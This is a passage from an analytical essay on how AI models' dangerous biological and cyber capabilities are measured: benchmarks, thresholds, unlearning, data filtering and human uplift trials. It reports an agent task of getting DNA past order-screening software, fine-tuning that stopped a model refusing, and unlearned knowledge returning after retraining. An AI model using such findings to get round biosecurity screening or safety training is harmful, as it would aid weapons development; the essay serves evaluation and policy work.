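Another group of tests asks models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA uses published procedures with errors added. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) introduced TroubleshootingBench for OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For this test, people with PhDs wrote down procedures that they had used and that aren't available online. They then described what happens when someone performs a particular step badly, and the model has to work out which step it was. The questions focus on physical steps, such as breaking up a tissue sample, where written instructions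 usually leave something out.

Some evaluators have moved from questions to tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents that could run programs and use other tools over many steps. The three tasks were to design DNA fragments that fit together into a longer sequence, to program a laboratory robot to join such fragments, and to get a sequence past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Biologists with PhDs or equivalent experience had up to five hours for each task and averaged 33%, 20% and 22% respectively. Every model that didn't refuse a task beat the median expert on it. The comparison slightly overstates the models' biological skill relative to the experts', because the tasks also require programming and some of the experts' mistakes were programming mistakes.

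Liu and colleagues also tested one of the tasks in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the robot's program, and a human assistant passed any error messages back to the model until the program ran. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. The model's success rate had been lower in simulation, where it didn't always check its own work, so the simulation score had, if anything, understated what it could do.

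### From an expert's score to a pass mark

OpenAI compares scores on several of these tests with an indicator threshold, a score that counts as a warning sign. For TroubleshootingBench, Wallace and colleagues set it at the 80th percentile of expert scores. On ProtocolQA, the 80th-percentile expert scores 54%. A multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge has an expert baseline of 80%, which is the score when the experts' most common answer to each question counts as the group's answer. None of these scores alone determines whether a model has reached the "High" level in OpenAI's framework. The company also considers threat models, safeguards and other evidence.

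"Expert level" therefore has several meanings. The mark for the virology test is an average, while the marks for pathogens and molecular biology exceed the median score of biologists who answered only questions in their own fields. The tacit-knowledge mark is harder to beat because a group's most popular answer is usually better than a typical member's. The marks also have sampling errors. Twelve experts took TroubleshootingBench, so the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, and one different recruit could have moved the mark. On ABC-Bench's fragment task, twelve experts averaged 33%, plus or minus 12 points.

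The larger difficulty is linking the score to harm. OpenAI's High level is about help to novices, but an 80th-percentile score on TroubleshootingBench means only that a model finds mistakes about as well as a good specialist. Nobody has shown that novices start to succeed when the model they use reaches that score, rather than the 50th or 95th percentile. The threshold was based on experts' scores, which are convenient because a developer can obtain them in a few weeks, and not on the harm it is meant to prevent.

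OpenAI still uses these tests. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October, lists ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and a virology troubleshooting test. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of biological evaluations for the High level and the Critical level above it. Newer evaluations don't always have a threshold. In one simulation, the model runs several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI, quoted by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, says it doesn't yet have "an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift from that test.

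Meta also published expert scores, but based its decision on a comparison with other models. Its Code World Model scored almost exactly at expert level, with 32.7% against 33% on molecular biology, 31.2% against 31% on pathogens and 23.8% against 22% on virology. If the expert score had been the pass mark, the model would have passed two tests and failed one, each by much less than the margin of error. Meta found that the model generally did no better than the three models people could already download, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to increase the risk. Reflection AI relied on a similar comparison when it rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited".

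Comparing a new model with existing ones is a sensible way to judge how much its release adds to the danger, since a criminal who can't get Meta's model can get a stronger one. But the baseline rises with every release. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any clear step along the way. If each new model scores two points higher than the best existing one, no single comparison will look alarming, but after ten releases the best score will have risen by 20 points.

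### When every model passes

A test is saturated when it no longer separates the models that people want to compare. WMDP is close to saturated because scores are near the maximum, and some of the remaining errors may be due to faulty questions. The pathogen test leaves room for higher scores, since the best of the 13 models scores only 61%, but even the worst scores 48.3%, which is above the expert mark of 31%. A rule that attached a duty to passing that mark would therefore treat all 13 alike.

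Raising the pass mark would separate the models again, but the new mark would be even less justified than the old one because it would no longer correspond to what experts know. It would also divide models whose scores barely differ. The top five scores on the pathogen test are within one point of each other, or one question on a 100-question test.

Rankings also depend on the kind of test. Beam ranked first of the 13 models on the pathogen questions but eleventh on ABC-Bench's fragment-design task. It passed 82% of its completed attempts at that task, while three other models passed all of theirs. Beam solved each of the ten design problems at least once in three tries, so the gap is mostly in reliability. According to SecureBio, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra improved slightly on virology and pathogens but did worse on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. A regulator would have recorded progress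 or decline depending on which of these tests it used.

### Contamination and secrecy

A test is contaminated if the model saw its questions, or close copies of them, in training. A high score may then reflect memory of the answers and be weak evidence that the model knows the subject. WMDP's questions are public, so a model could be trained on them by accident. Wallace and colleagues deliberately trained gpt-oss further on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, among other material, to find out how capable a determined attacker could make it. That was a reasonable use of the questions, but it meant WMDP could no longer serve as a test of the resulting model.

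A model with web access can also look the answers up, so the same researchers blocked the website that hosts ProtocolQA's source material. It is safer to use material that has never been online, as TroubleshootingBench does. In OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which Turner also describes, a model has to predict the results of biological experiments that seven academics haven't yet shared publicly. It includes only 21 results because unpublished experiments are hard to obtain.

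Developers can also keep the questions secret, as Meta does with its BioKnowledge Proxy. This keeps them from attackers too, but it makes errors harder to find. Outsiders found the ambiguous and wrong questions in Bojie Li's fact-recall probes because he had published them. Marking software can also distort a score. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the virology test's answer template, and Reflection AI had to correct the grader so that it wouldn't count their answers as missing.

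An independent body such as SecureBio can hold the questions and run the same test for many companies. This is better than letting each company grade its own secret test, and several reviewers will catch some mistakes. A company that challenged its classification in court would still want its own experts to see the questions, and the judge would have to find a way to let them do so without making the questions public.

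### Having knowledge and using it

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a biologist by training who writes on AI and biology, suggests treating evaluations like any other experiment and asking what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports. The virology test measures whether a model can pick out the correct statements about a laboratory problem. A high score supports the claim that the model knows many things that virologists know, but not the claim that it could guide a beginner through the experiment. Reflection AI makes the same point about its own results.

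OpenAI's researchers have made a similar criticism of biology tests in general. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues argue that the vast majority consist of narrow questions that test only knowledge, while real research is often ambiguous. Their alternative has 750 tasks written by experts. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces another test, with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy charts in scientific papers can hide how unclear real results are.

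*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) is the clearest attempt to separate knowledge from its use. It comes from Gamow Labs, a company that produces biological data for training and testing AI, and has 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. (LabBench is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA.) In each task, an agent receives everything the laboratory knew at the time of a decision and must say what to do next. Graders check the answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

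GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while three other agents scored much lower. The agents were much better at interpreting old experiments than at choosing new ones. Overall, the five agents met 47% of the criteria that involved identifying something and 21% of those that involved choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

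Reilly and colleagues then selected five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each task. The hints pointed GPT-6 Astra towards evidence it already had, without giving the answer, and it got all five decisions right. In one task, a compound that killed cells had also set off an early signal, and it was unclear whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents had designed the experiment that would settle this but ranked it second. After the hint "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", GPT-6 Astra ranked it first, and its score on the task rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

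These results are suggestive but limited. Each hinted task had only one run, and Gamow Labs sells the kind of data that would help with the weakness it reports. The developers also reworked any task that was trivial for their test solver, so the scores don't show how often agents fail at ordinary decisions. Laboratories make mistakes, and a good biologist might have disagreed with some of the decisions in the answer key. It is also debatable whether the hints only redirected the model's attention, as the researchers believe, because knowing to start with the experiment that separates causes from incidental factors is a large part of being a good experimenter.

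Still, the model didn't make the right choice before the hint, even though the facts it needed were available to it. A knowledge test would have given it credit for those facts. How dangerous they are depends on who is asking. An experienced biologist would think to ask which experiment separates cause from effect, and would get the better answer, but a novice probably wouldn't, and OpenAI's threshold is about novices.

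There is similar evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores almost three times as high as experts on the virology test. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version without safeguards and see whether simple, open-ended prompts would draw out dangerous ideas. In their report, which Turner quotes, they found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

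### Using a low score to rule danger out

Defenders of these tests can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a low score is informative. If a test shows that a model lacks knowledge it needs to give dangerous help, then the model can't give that help. Wallace and colleagues likewise argue that a low score on their cybersecurity tests is a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to reach the High level, though a high score doesn't guarantee that it has reached that level.

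A low score on a knowledge test can be much stronger evidence than a high one. Suppose a regulator believes that one model in five could give dangerous help. Of the models that could, 95% score above the expert mark, but so do 60% of those that couldn't. A model that scores below the mark then has about a 3% chance of being dangerous, down from 20%. A model that scores above it has a 28% chance, which is weak grounds for a ban. On these figures, the test is good for deciding which models need no further examination but poor for showing that a model is dangerous.

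The argument depends on dangerous models rarely scoring low, but they might do so for several reasons, the simplest being refusal. On a set of long-answer questions about biological threats, where experts score roughly 20%, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it further, partly to stop it refusing, it scored above the experts. Anyone with the technical skill could do similar training on a downloaded copy, so the zero was not evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. If a quarter of the dangerous models in the example scored low for reasons like this, a model with a low score would have a 14% chance of being dangerous instead of 3%.

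Weak elicitation also lowers scores. Meta found that its model did best on the text-only biology and chemistry tests without its standard instructions, and reported those higher scores. A company that wanted a low score could choose not to look for a better set-up. Scores also depend on the tools a model is given. Wallace and colleagues report that browsing substantially improves results on biology evaluations.

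The inference also fails if the missing knowledge isn't necessary. A low virology score is weak evidence about how much a model could help with a toxin or a computer attack, and a model that lacks one technique may know another that serves the same purpose. The user may also supply what the model lacks. Meta's framework includes threats from skilled attackers as well as unskilled ones, and a skilled attacker might need help only with the parts that the test doesn't cover.

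Even if a low score reliably rules out dangerous capability, that helps only with models that score low, and few leading models still do. All 13 open-weight models beat the expert mark on the pathogen test, so it could not rule out dangerous capability in any of them. The test can still clear small or specialised models, so that evaluators don't have to examine them more closely. For the most capable models, a regulator would have to find a harder test on which a low score still rules out dangerous capability, or measure directly how much the model helps people.

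## What removing knowledge from a model shows

If a model's knowledge came in separate units, a developer could remove the dangerous ones and report how much the total fell. Scores on other subjects wouldn't change, and a second examiner would find the same lower total a month later. Developers have tried two ways to remove dangerous knowledge. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it stops answering questions about a topic. Data filtering keeps text about the topic out of the pretraining data, so the model never learns it.

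### Unlearning

To remove knowledge of a topic from a model, engineers start with one collection of text on that topic (the forget set) and another on what they want the model to keep (the retain set). The simplest method reverses ordinary training. The model predicts passages from the forget set, and the software adjusts the parameters to make those predictions worse. Too much of this can ruin the whole model, so later versions of the method also train it on the retain set.

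Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which came out with the WMDP test in 2024, works on the model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a prediction:

1. The model reads a passage from the forget set, and the software adjusts the parameters to push the internal activity towards a random pattern.
2. The model reads a passage from the retain set, and the software adjusts the parameters to keep the activity as it was in the original model.
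3. The software repeats both steps until the model does badly on the topic and still does well elsewhere.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared nine unlearning methods and found that RMU worked best on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. RMU lowered the model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 44.1%. Jin and colleagues then trained the model on another 250 million fragments of text, as companies ordinarily do to make a model more useful, and the score rose to 78.3%. Guessing earns 25%, so a regulator who tested the model before this further training might have concluded that two-thirds of its hazardous knowledge was gone.

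Jin and colleagues report that in 2024 Doshi and Stickland restored unlearned knowledge by training models on unrelated data. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes similar work by Hu and colleagues, who used small amounts of loosely related, harmless text to restore models' earlier behaviour. A model can't learn answers from text that doesn't contain them, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

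Newer experiments test this more directly. *Erase or Hide* (2025) applied five unlearning methods to a model with 3 billion parameters, retrained it on 10% or 30% of the forgotten items, and tested it on the rest. The model recovered much of what it had supposedly lost. Most of the unlearned models also recovered after training on harmless text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares unlearned models with one that never saw the material. Harmless training should not lead that model to produce the forgotten content, but it tends to bring the content back in an unlearned model.

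When the retraining text contains the answers, the evidence is how fast the model relearns them. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory this way in the 1880s, by timing how much faster he relearned lists of syllables he could no longer recite. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that resists relearning better than several rivals, but not as well as a new model trained without the material. *BLADE* (2026) reports that an AI judge gave its method near-perfect scores for forgetting, but the method also did worse after one round of retraining on the forgotten text. Both papers used invented facts about fictional authors, rather than real knowledge like Qwen3.5's biology. Invented facts may be easier to hide and revive than knowledge from pretraining.

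Unlearning can therefore lower a score while much of the information stays in the parameters. Under a legal limit of 50%, the unlearned Qwen3.5 would have passed inspection and then exceeded the limit after routine training not meant as an attack. A regulator could ask the examiner to retrain a copy before testing it, but would have to decide how much retraining was fair, because with enough of it any capable model could learn the subject from scratch.

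### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full collection of text and some on filtered versions. To build the filter, they used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology, then flagged every document in the collection containing at least two of the terms. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, which were 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final part. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final part and restore the harmless ones, so only 5% were removed from that part.

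To measure the effect, the researchers first had to fix the test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, close to the roughly 50% at which they had stopped training their unfiltered model. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version, with 1,076 questions, in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. The researchers saw no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

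The filtered models also held up well under retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid those added safeguards but left the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject unchanged, as one would expect if the models had never learned the information.

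O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text to train on, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed fragments of text from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology, but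 no worse on other subjects. Undoing the filter took 13 times as much retraining as undoing RMU.

The factor of 7,000 can't be a measure of how much medicine the filter removed, because it grew with the size of the model while the definition of medicine stayed the same. The small loss in biology also fits the holists' view that knowledge of one subject depends partly on knowledge of related subjects.

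Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in documents that were otherwise in English. When they deliberately added labelling errors, even a small increase made the filter noticeably less effective. A deeper problem is that their classifier detects text that contains medical knowledge, while the goal is to remove text that makes a model better at medicine, some of which may never mention a disease.

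### Removable compartments

Another approach is to let the model learn the subject in a part that engineers can remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology in a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Passages that a classifier confidently labelled as biology could change only a reserved set of parameters. For passages it confidently labelled as something else, the software switched those parameters off, so that the model learned to work without them. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. The model then needed 92 million fragments of biology text to relearn the subject, while a model treated with RMU needed 13 million. With this method, learning everything else took about 6% more compute.

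Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to models that have already finished pretraining. They used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks ("experts") and send each fragment of text to a few of them. They added new experts, steered the hazardous material into them and then removed them. Qwen3.5's score on the biology questions fell to 32.4%, and after the same 250 million fragments of further training it was still only 42.8%. But in their design, the developer does that training with the extra experts attached and removes them afterwards. Someone else who retrained the released model wouldn't have those experts to absorb the hazardous material, so its score might rise further.

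These experiments give some support to the idea that a model's knowledge can be counted, because they produce a part of the model that engineers can remove. But the engineers created that part themselves, and it holds a whole subject, so removing it doesn't show how many facts it contained.

### Supplying the text in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested their filtered models with the missing information in the prompt. They had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 biology abstracts that an expert could answer from memory but a non-expert could answer only after reading the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. The filter had removed facts about the subject, but the models could still use information they were given about it.

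A safeguard called circuit-breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the abstracts. But no model held up when it was both retrained and given the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text could read it without the model, so the extra help may be small. This argument is convincing when the answer is in the abstract, but less so when a beginner needs help understanding the paper and applying it to a failed experiment.

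In another experiment, the researchers trained models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the dangerous facts harder to relearn. This often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to use hints in the questions. If so, part of a score on such a test can come from familiarity with the subject rather than knowledge of the facts.

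### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering depends on a dangerous ability coming mainly from text about the dangerous subject, but an October 2026 release by Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, suggests that this isn't always so. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with far more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to attack software rose steadily as this training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release and kept the general programming material.

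The company then tested whether the model could exploit a recently disclosed flaw in a program, given the program, its source code, a short hint and three attempts. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

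On these figures, the extra training added 57.5 points, and removing the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Allowing three attempts per task makes the effect of removal look smaller, because it narrows the gaps between high scores. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the success rate on a single attempt would be about 54% with the security material, 43% without it and 13% for Kimi K3. The removal would then have undone more than a quarter of the gain, so most of the improvement remained by either measure.

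The most likely explanation is that attacking a program takes much the same skills as repairing one. Both require reading unfamiliar code, guessing how it will handle an odd input, testing the guess and trying again if it is wrong. Similarly, a baker who has never seen a brioche recipe, but has made hundreds of other loaves and knows what butter and eggs do to dough, can probably come close to making it.

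The case isn't a clean test of filtering. Maier describes removal only from the later stages of training, so the model presumably still had whatever it had learned about security in pretraining, and filtering that stage too might have lowered the score further. But Kimi K3 had the same pretraining and scored 33%. Whatever it knew about security was not enough for a high score, and further training without the material Moonshot removed more than doubled the result. (Some security material may have slipped past the filter.)

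O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of the documents, but not for broad tendencies such as rudeness. Skill at finding software flaws seems more like a broad tendency, because so much ordinary programming contributes to it. For biological weapons, it isn't clear how much of the danger lies in rare facts and how much in a general ability to solve laboratory problems. The more the danger lies in general ability, the less a developer can reduce it by removing text.

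### Counting data instead

A regulator who can't count what is in a model might try to count what went into it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter control of access at each one:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None required |
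| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Traits of variants more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

The rules would cover only newly created data. At the two highest levels, researchers would run their programs on secure computers that hold the data instead of taking copies. An independent Pathogen Data Board would define each level exactly, by virus family, type of measurement and quantity of data.

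Some early evidence supports the approach. Bloomfield and colleagues report that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made ESM3, a protein model, noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2, a genome model, did poorly on human viruses after its developers left out a broad class of viral genomes, but further training on sequences from human viruses improved its predictions of sequences it hadn't seen. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) likewise found that filtering protein models' training data is effective and selective, but that the effects don't necessarily survive further training. This is a reason to control the data themselves, since filtering achieves little if anyone can download the excluded data and train the model on them.

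Data are easier to count than knowledge because documents, gene sequences and fragments of text are definite units. Two auditors with the same files should get the same total. A developer also knows the total before training begins, which gives the early notice that California's legislators wanted.

Counting only the dangerous data is also difficult. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien's classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. In a collection with 5,000 hazardous documents, a classifier with those rates would flag about 11,100 documents, of which about 6,200 would be harmless, and would miss 100 hazardous ones. An auditor who used a stricter standard for flagging documents would report a much lower total for the same collection.

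Even a correct total would be a poor measure of what a model could learn from the data. Ten copies of a paper count as ten documents but contain no more information than one, and a model may learn more from one table of measurements than from a thousand news stories about an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues grade data instead, which avoids adding unlike things. But grades only rank data, and nobody can say how many level 2 files are as dangerous as one level 4 file. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which sorts biological AI by capability, accessibility and possible consequences, calls its tiers a "coordinating heuristic" and not a validated score.

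The grades also depend on judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research rules for asking scientists what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, but they define each of their own levels above 0 by what the data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They expect the Board to replace these definitions with objective ones, and they describe the present levels as hypotheses to test.

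The central assumption behind the data levels is that data mainly teach a model things closely related to their content. The paper acknowledges a possible counterexample, since some models predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect. If such models generalise well enough, the levels will need revision. A data rule is therefore most likely to work for specialised biological models whose abilities depend on scarce and expensive measurements. It would have done much less to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept most of its skill at attacking software after Moonshot removed the security material.

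## Uplift studies

To measure uplift directly, researchers usually divide volunteers at random into two groups, give both the same task and let only one group use the model. Uplift is the difference between the groups' results. The weapons thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all concern this difference, so an uplift study measures what they describe more closely than a count of facts or a test score does. But uplift studies are slow and expensive, and two careful teams can get very different figures for models of the same generation.

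### Ratio or difference

Suppose one beginner in 1,000 can finish a hard task with a search engine, and ten in 1,000 can if they also have a model. The model raises the success rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the gain is only 0.9 percentage points. On an easier task, the model raises the rate from 50% to 80%, which is only a 1.6-fold increase but a gain of 30 points. The model's help with the hard task would count as more serious than its help with the easier one under a law that defined uplift as a ratio, but less serious under a law that used the difference.

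The difference between the two success rates is easier to connect to harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. That is 9 per 1,000 people for the hard task and 300 per 1,000 for the easy one. But "0.9 points" sounds negligible, and nine more successes per 1,000 attempts is a very large change if a single success could kill thousands of people. A regulator would need to see both success rates.

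Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio. They define uplift as

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI)

so a U of 1 means that the model adds nothing. They like the ratio because it is easy to explain and has no unit, which should let researchers compare studies that score performance in different ways. That second advantage is doubtful. In the ten-step bread recipe, a baker who gets 90% of the steps right instead of 80% has a U of about 1.1 if the examiner counts steps. If the examiner counts good loaves, the chance of success rises from 11% to 35%, and U is more than 3.

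The ratio also breaks down when nobody succeeds without the model, because the formula then divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the infinite result as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if the task is impossible without AI, but a small study can't establish this. If ten people try and all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. One lucky success in the group using the model would then make the measured uplift infinite.

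### Choices that change the result

An uplift study's result depends largely on whom the researchers recruit. RAND ran a trial for Britain's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that access to AI raised completion of the easiest attack by 18 points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant, so chance may explain part of the contrast, but people who can already do most of a task also have less to gain from AI.

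The comparison group's tools matter just as much. Almost any model would look useful if that group had only one old textbook. Recent studies generally let the group use the whole internet but block AI, including the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results.

Choosing the task is harder. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) at the Los Alamos laboratory think a task must above all be safe, and then hard enough that few or none of the comparison group can finish it, since a study can't detect much uplift if most people succeed without AI. But if the task is very hard, both groups fail, as happened with the more difficult attacks in RAND's trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect that finding a task both realistic and suitably hard would take an immense number of trial runs.

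One small study shows how much measured uplift can depend on the number of attempts people get. Ten laboratory employees with no experience of practical biology tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, five of them with OpenAI's o1 and five with only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model succeeded and one without it did, a ratio of 3. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, and the ratio had fallen to 1.3. Groups of five are too small to support either ratio, and staff helped people who got stuck.

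Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. A study with safeguards on measures the product the public can use, while a study with them off measures what the model could do for someone who got around them. The second is closer to what a capability threshold is about, and it is the one that matters for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

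### Plans on paper

In early uplift studies, participants planned an attack but did no laboratory work. In early 2024 RAND found no significant difference between the attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. OpenAI ran a similar study with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

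Anthropic's later trial had more influence on a company's decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed no such trial for the other six companies it compared, although OpenAI had run its own study the year before.

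Anthropic's trials, which scored written plans from a few dozen people, found notable uplift, and this contributed to the company's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, judged the decision largely justified but didn't think existing evaluations gave strong evidence that a model could help amateurs develop biological weapons. A plan can score well and still fail in the laboratory. Epoch AI concluded that answering the sceptics would probably take studies of people doing physical work.

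### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the largest such study in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone.

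The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, so they had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and order materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

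The trial used five tasks to represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was low-risk and can't reproduce on its own. Three of the tasks were the core of the process: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The main question was how many people would complete all three.

Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models greatly reducing people's chances of success or more than doubling them. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

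Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Growing cells came closest, at 5.9%. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. But this comparison is weaker because it leaves out people who dropped out, and those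 who left one group may have differed from those who left the other.

In an analysis they hadn't planned before the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed every step except the final step of assembling DNA. Depending on the task, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

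The models therefore probably helped beginners start and make progress, but there is no clear evidence that they helped beginners finish. If a threat depends on a finished product, this partial progress may not matter. It would matter more if people had longer than eight weeks, since someone who has reached a late step is presumably closer to finishing.

Participants who succeeded at one task were also more likely to succeed at another. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both, but at least 5.2% and 6.6% did. Aptitude or persistence seems to have mattered a good deal. This is a problem for a measure based on group averages, because a regulator worries about the few people most able to use the help.

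The result surprised most specialists, which suggests that expert opinion is a poor substitute for running the trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions but no special knowledge of virology, expected 8% and 16%.

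### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect a difference that large. The tasks were much harder than expected, and there were so few successes that the trial lost most of its power.

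A standard approximation gives the number of people each group needs for 80% power at the usual level of significance:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

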